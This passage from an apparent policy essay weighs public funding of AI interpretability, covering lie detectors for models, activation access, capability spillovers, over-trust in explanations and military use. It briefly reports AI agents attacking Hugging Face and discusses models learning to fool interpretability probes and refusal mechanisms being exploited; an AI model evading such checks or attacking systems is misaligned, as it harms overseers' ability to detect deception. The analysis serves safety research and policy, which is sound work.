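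Cheaper research would also make prizes more practical. If AI agents cut each team's costs from $6 million to $2 million, a single prize of just over $30 million would be enough.

### People, computing power or access

AI agents are already changing what a research team needs. Two researchers at EleutherAI built and tested about 290 lie detectors in roughly a month, because agents did much of the programming and ran experiments in parallel. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a more automated system. A person gives it a topic, and its agents propose hypotheses, test them with a library of 32 interpretability methods and check the results.

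The AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) were better at doing experiments than at drawing conclusions from them. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with hardly any help, but human experts found serious faults in their reasoning. One expert called a conclusion "a huge leap" from a limited set of experiments.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in interpretability itself. Agents had to find the best feature for a concept, such as Portuguese text, in a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features. The benchmark compared each choice with one made by experts.

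| What the score measures | Best agent | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the feature responds only to the concept | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Whether strengthening the feature brings the concept into the model's writing | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that correlated with the concept, but much worse at finding one that influenced the model's behaviour. They also often misread their own measurements.

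A grant should therefore probably pay for fewer junior programmers than it would have in 2024, and more computing power for agents. With $1 million, for example, a university could hire five researchers at $200,000 each, or hire two experienced ones and spend the remaining $600,000 on computing. The second team could run far more experiments, but only if its two researchers had time to check the conclusions. It would also train fewer people, which matters if the field will still need experts in the 2030s.

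Access to a model's internal layers can improve a lie detector more than extra training data or a larger detector can. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open models, varying the number of training conversations, the detector's size and its access to the model's internal layers. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without that access scored 90% on average. Those trained on only 100 conversations, but with the activations from one layer near the output, scored 92%. Using 3,000 conversations and that one layer raised the score to 98%. Making the detector 25 times larger added at most 3.5 percentage points.

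Most of the benefit came from that single layer, and each further layer added a point or less on average. Governments could therefore ask a company that won't hand over its whole model to share activations from one layer instead. The company might agree, since this would reveal less about how it built the model.

More access didn't reliably help the detectors catch new kinds of lie, and sometimes it made them worse. For a different task, measuring whether a model treated two groups equally, more data and a larger detector helped more than access did. The study varied only the size of the detector, so it doesn't show how much a team would gain by running hundreds of agents.

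Funding alone can't give researchers access to a closed model. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't prompt the main model involved. Higher salaries or faster computers would not have removed those limits.

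Research agreements could give researchers access to the internals of companies' models if the government offered something the companies wanted in return. For example, an agency could require any company that sells it a frontier model to let approved researchers record activations from at least one layer. This would be easier to enforce than a preference for interpretable systems, because an official can check whether researchers received the activations without judging how well anyone understands the model.

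## Could public funding make the risk worse?

Funding explainable AI could do harm even if the research succeeds. Researchers may use a better understanding of models to build more powerful ones. Inspectors may approve a dangerous model because they trust a wrong explanation, and armed forces may hand more decisions to AI because they think they understand it.

### Help for building more powerful AI

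In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published an analysis of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. That December, other researchers drew on this work to design H3, a new type of language model. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed to compare its words. H3 replaces most of that step with one that needs only slightly more than double the computation. According to the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a later design, Hyena, built on H3, and its designers also credited interpretability research.

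The post's author doubted that either design would speed up AI much. A commenter knew of other improvements credited to interpretability, but none that had lasted as models grew.

Christopher Potts of Stanford University gives interpretability more credit. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) points out that Zeiler and Fergus used a method for studying image networks to find a record-breaking one in 2013. He also thinks careful study of language models led to better ways of representing word order, which helped today's models handle very long texts. That improvement has lasted, although Potts counts it as interpretability only in a broad sense. He reports no comparable success in safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, for example, developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions.

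Interpretability has since become more useful for safety, as Anthropic's 2026 audits show, but also for training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) describes how Goodfire made Google's Gemma 3 less likely to state falsehoods. Goodfire used probes inside the model to flag doubtful claims, and rewarded the model during training for withdrawing or correcting them. False claims fell by 58% when the probes kept running after training, but only 10 percentage points of that drop came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

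Fewer falsehoods make a model safer, but rewards from probes could have much wider uses. Each one cost about a ninetieth as much as a reward from the larger AI model that originally checked the claims. Companies find it easiest to train models on tasks that a computer can score automatically, such as maths, so a cheap way to score other work could help them improve models at almost anything.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a more ambitious plan, to control what a model learns from each example. A model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang, and Goodfire wants to be able to keep only the maths. It expects this to help models learn more from less data. Goodfire says it isn't trying to build superintelligence through AI that improves itself, but companies that make no such promise can also read its papers.

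Other researchers have similar aims. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, present interpretability as a way to improve models' abilities and efficiency as well as their alignment. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls for using models' internals to design better training. More capable AI is also one of the intended benefits of AI Forge. When DARPA launched the programme, Erwin Gianchandani of NSF said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

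It is hard to tell whether interpretability research helps safety more than capability. One commenter on the H3 post expected most interpretability advances to go towards capability, because that is the easier problem and more people work on it. Another replied that this doesn't follow, because one more way to make models powerful adds little if many already exist, while the first good way to make them safe could be decisive.

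The small effect of interpretability research on AI capability so far is only mildly reassuring. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post that collects researchers' views, suggests that the methods may have been too weak to help with either safety or capability. If so, they will become useful for both at about the same time. One contributor thinks that detecting deception may require understanding language models well enough to write a simple one by hand, and that this knowledge could also make AI much more powerful.

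In the earlier timing example, if dangerous AI arrives after six years, funding raises the chance that interpretability is ready from 20% to 60%. If the funded research also brought dangerous AI forward by three months, the chance would be 53%. To cancel the whole benefit, it would have to bring dangerous AI forward by a year and a half, which is hard to believe of a $40 million programme when companies spend hundreds of billions. But if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive after four years, bringing it forward by three months would be enough to cancel the benefit. Earlier arrival would also leave less time for every other kind of safety work.

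Publication rules could limit the harm. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommends showing the riskiest findings only to a small, trusted group at first, and publishing the rest widely. Stephen Casper, one of the contributors, thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Nanda worries that secrecy would hold back a field that needs to grow.

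AI Forge expects teams to release their work for anyone to use. Barez and colleagues also oppose restricting interpretability research, because outsiders can find its mistakes only if they can see it. But they want researchers to work with developers to fix any weakness they find before publishing its details. For example, an account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help an attacker write requests that don't trigger the refusal.

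Choosing topics carefully may work better than secrecy. Companies already have good reason to pay for methods that make training cheaper, so a public funder could leave those methods to them and pay for lie detectors and hidden tests instead. However, a narrow programme might miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. Funders have no settled rule for making these choices. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Sharkey and colleagues, lists how to limit the field's risks as an open question.

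### Explanations that people trust too much

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting its right advice. A good explanation would reduce both.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right three quarters of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw an explanation and separate advice based on each type of data. The table applies the results to 1,000 decisions.

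| | Overall advice only | With explanations and separate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 750) | 509 | 581 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 250) | 141 | 162 |

The extra information raised the share of good decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the AI more often. They got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations alone raised the share to 63.9%, so explanations may account for only part of the change.

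With the extra information, people accepted 72 more pieces of right advice and 21 more pieces of wrong advice. The information therefore does more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is at least 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Wrongly accepting advice that a frontier model is safe to release could be thousands of times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found a similar pattern. People who saw the outcomes the AI predicted overrode only 29.1% of its wrong recommendations, compared with an average of 35.1% across all three groups in the study. Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group, so a funder who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem.

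Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) describes a test in which people solved mazes with help from an AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted. On hard mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, probably because tracing a route is much quicker than solving a hard maze. Inspectors rarely have such an easy way to check a tool's explanation of a model.

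None of these participants was an expert inspecting a frontier model. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether interpretability tools make such experts more likely to approve a dangerous model. Experts may do better because they have more time and can test an explanation by changing the model's activations.

But experts can also accept an incomplete explanation. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained to do a type of algebra. In 2023, one team published an explanation of how the networks worked. In 2024, another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a frontier model, and nothing in their training rewarded concealment.

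The best reply is that companies already release models based on behavioural tests, which can also give misleading results. A flawed interpretability tool still helps if they use it as an extra check. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 1.2% of those that passed a good test were dangerous, compared with 4.5% for a poor one. Using both tests would lower the figure to about 1.0%, as long as their errors were independent. But if a company replaced the good test with the poor one, perhaps because the poor test's results looked more scientific, its released models would be almost four times as likely to be dangerous.

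As Amodei and Nanda warned, using interpretability in training could also spoil it as a check. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with slower, different ones. In Goodfire's work on false claims, the probes still worked after training. But Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models store concepts, so a model that learned to fool one might fool others too. A public funder could pay for tests that developers never see. This would protect the tests, but other researchers couldn't check them.

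A funder can limit false confidence cheaply by requiring teams to report how much of a model they examined. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report that they found no deception in the parts they searched, rather than claim that the model contains none.

Testing the tools on real inspectors would cost more. Suppose inspectors miss 40% of dangerous models without a tool, and a funder wants a good chance of noticing if the tool raises this to 50%. The funder would need about 390 inspections of dangerous models with the tool and 390 without, which would cost $780,000 at an assumed $1,000 each. The test should also include an equal number of safe models, so that inspectors couldn't succeed by flagging everything, and this would bring the total to nearly $1.6 million. That is slightly more than the cap for one AI Forge project, and seems a reasonable price for finding out whether a tool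 does harm.

Inspectors could also be required to get a second opinion. In the three randomised experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who were always shown a second opinion accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. For frontier models, the requirement is probably worthwhile despite this drawback.

### Research for the armed forces

DARPA expects AI Forge to "accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies". Many of those uses will not involve weapons, but DARPA also wants AI that soldiers can trust to make life-or-death recommendations, according to the Department of War's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*. Better explanations could therefore lead commanders to use AI in decisions about killing that they now leave to people.

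A military funder may also want to increase trust in AI for its own sake. CoVar (2026), a defence contractor, announced a DARPA contract to study what makes people willing to delegate difficult decisions to AI. The company blames a lack of trust for the slow adoption of AI in critical systems and expects its research to speed up adoption. The contract is separate from AI Forge, but it shows why a programme needs to measure whether trust is justified as well as whether it rises.

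*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push for AI lets technologists decide how much risk is acceptable in matters of life and death, when governments and legislatures should decide. This criticism could apply to AI Forge, because AI companies and defence officials agreed on its research problems at a workshop.

DARPA replies in its guide for applicants that AI is already entering "warfighting functions". Some of these systems will have to act faster than people can supervise them, and DARPA says companies are neglecting the problems this creates. Brandie Nonnecke of Americans for Responsible Innovation also thinks that opaque AI in defence is a serious security risk (Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan*). On this view, refusing to fund the research would make military AI less reliable without reducing the amount of it.

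This is a good argument for systems that the armed forces will use anyway. It is weaker for systems they would not use until they trusted them, and DARPA's hope of speeding up adoption implies that such systems exist. If research prevented 400 of the 500 failures per 10,000 uses in the invented military example, the armed forces could use the system five times as often before total failures returned to 500. This count also excludes harm from systems that work as intended.

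Some people object to military funding on principle. In a forum discussion of *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded alignment project, a supporter answered a moral objection by saying that the work was fundamental science, in the same category as NSF grants. That description is fair, but being fundamental science doesn't limit what the armed forces do with the results.

In *Fundamental research*, DARPA promises that such work will be free from publication restrictions. Other research can face restrictions and a security review before release, according to DARPA's *Public release*. Keeping AI Forge to fundamental research would therefore let outsiders continue to check its results, but any finding that makes AI more powerful would also be public.

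More civilian control could protect research on catastrophic risk from military priorities. NSF already co-leads AI Forge, but DARPA is in charge. DARPA asked interested universities to describe their national security partnerships, a request that may favour those with military ties. Congress could let NSF alone spend a quarter of the $40 million on detecting deceptive models and keeping AI under human control. That would pay for six projects at the maximum funding per project. The armed forces would get less research on their own problems, and NSF might have to negotiate its own access to companies' models.

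Civilian control would change which questions researchers study, but not who can use their findings. AI Forge's open licences allow any use, including weapons. Limits on lethal uses of AI would have to come from laws or military policy.
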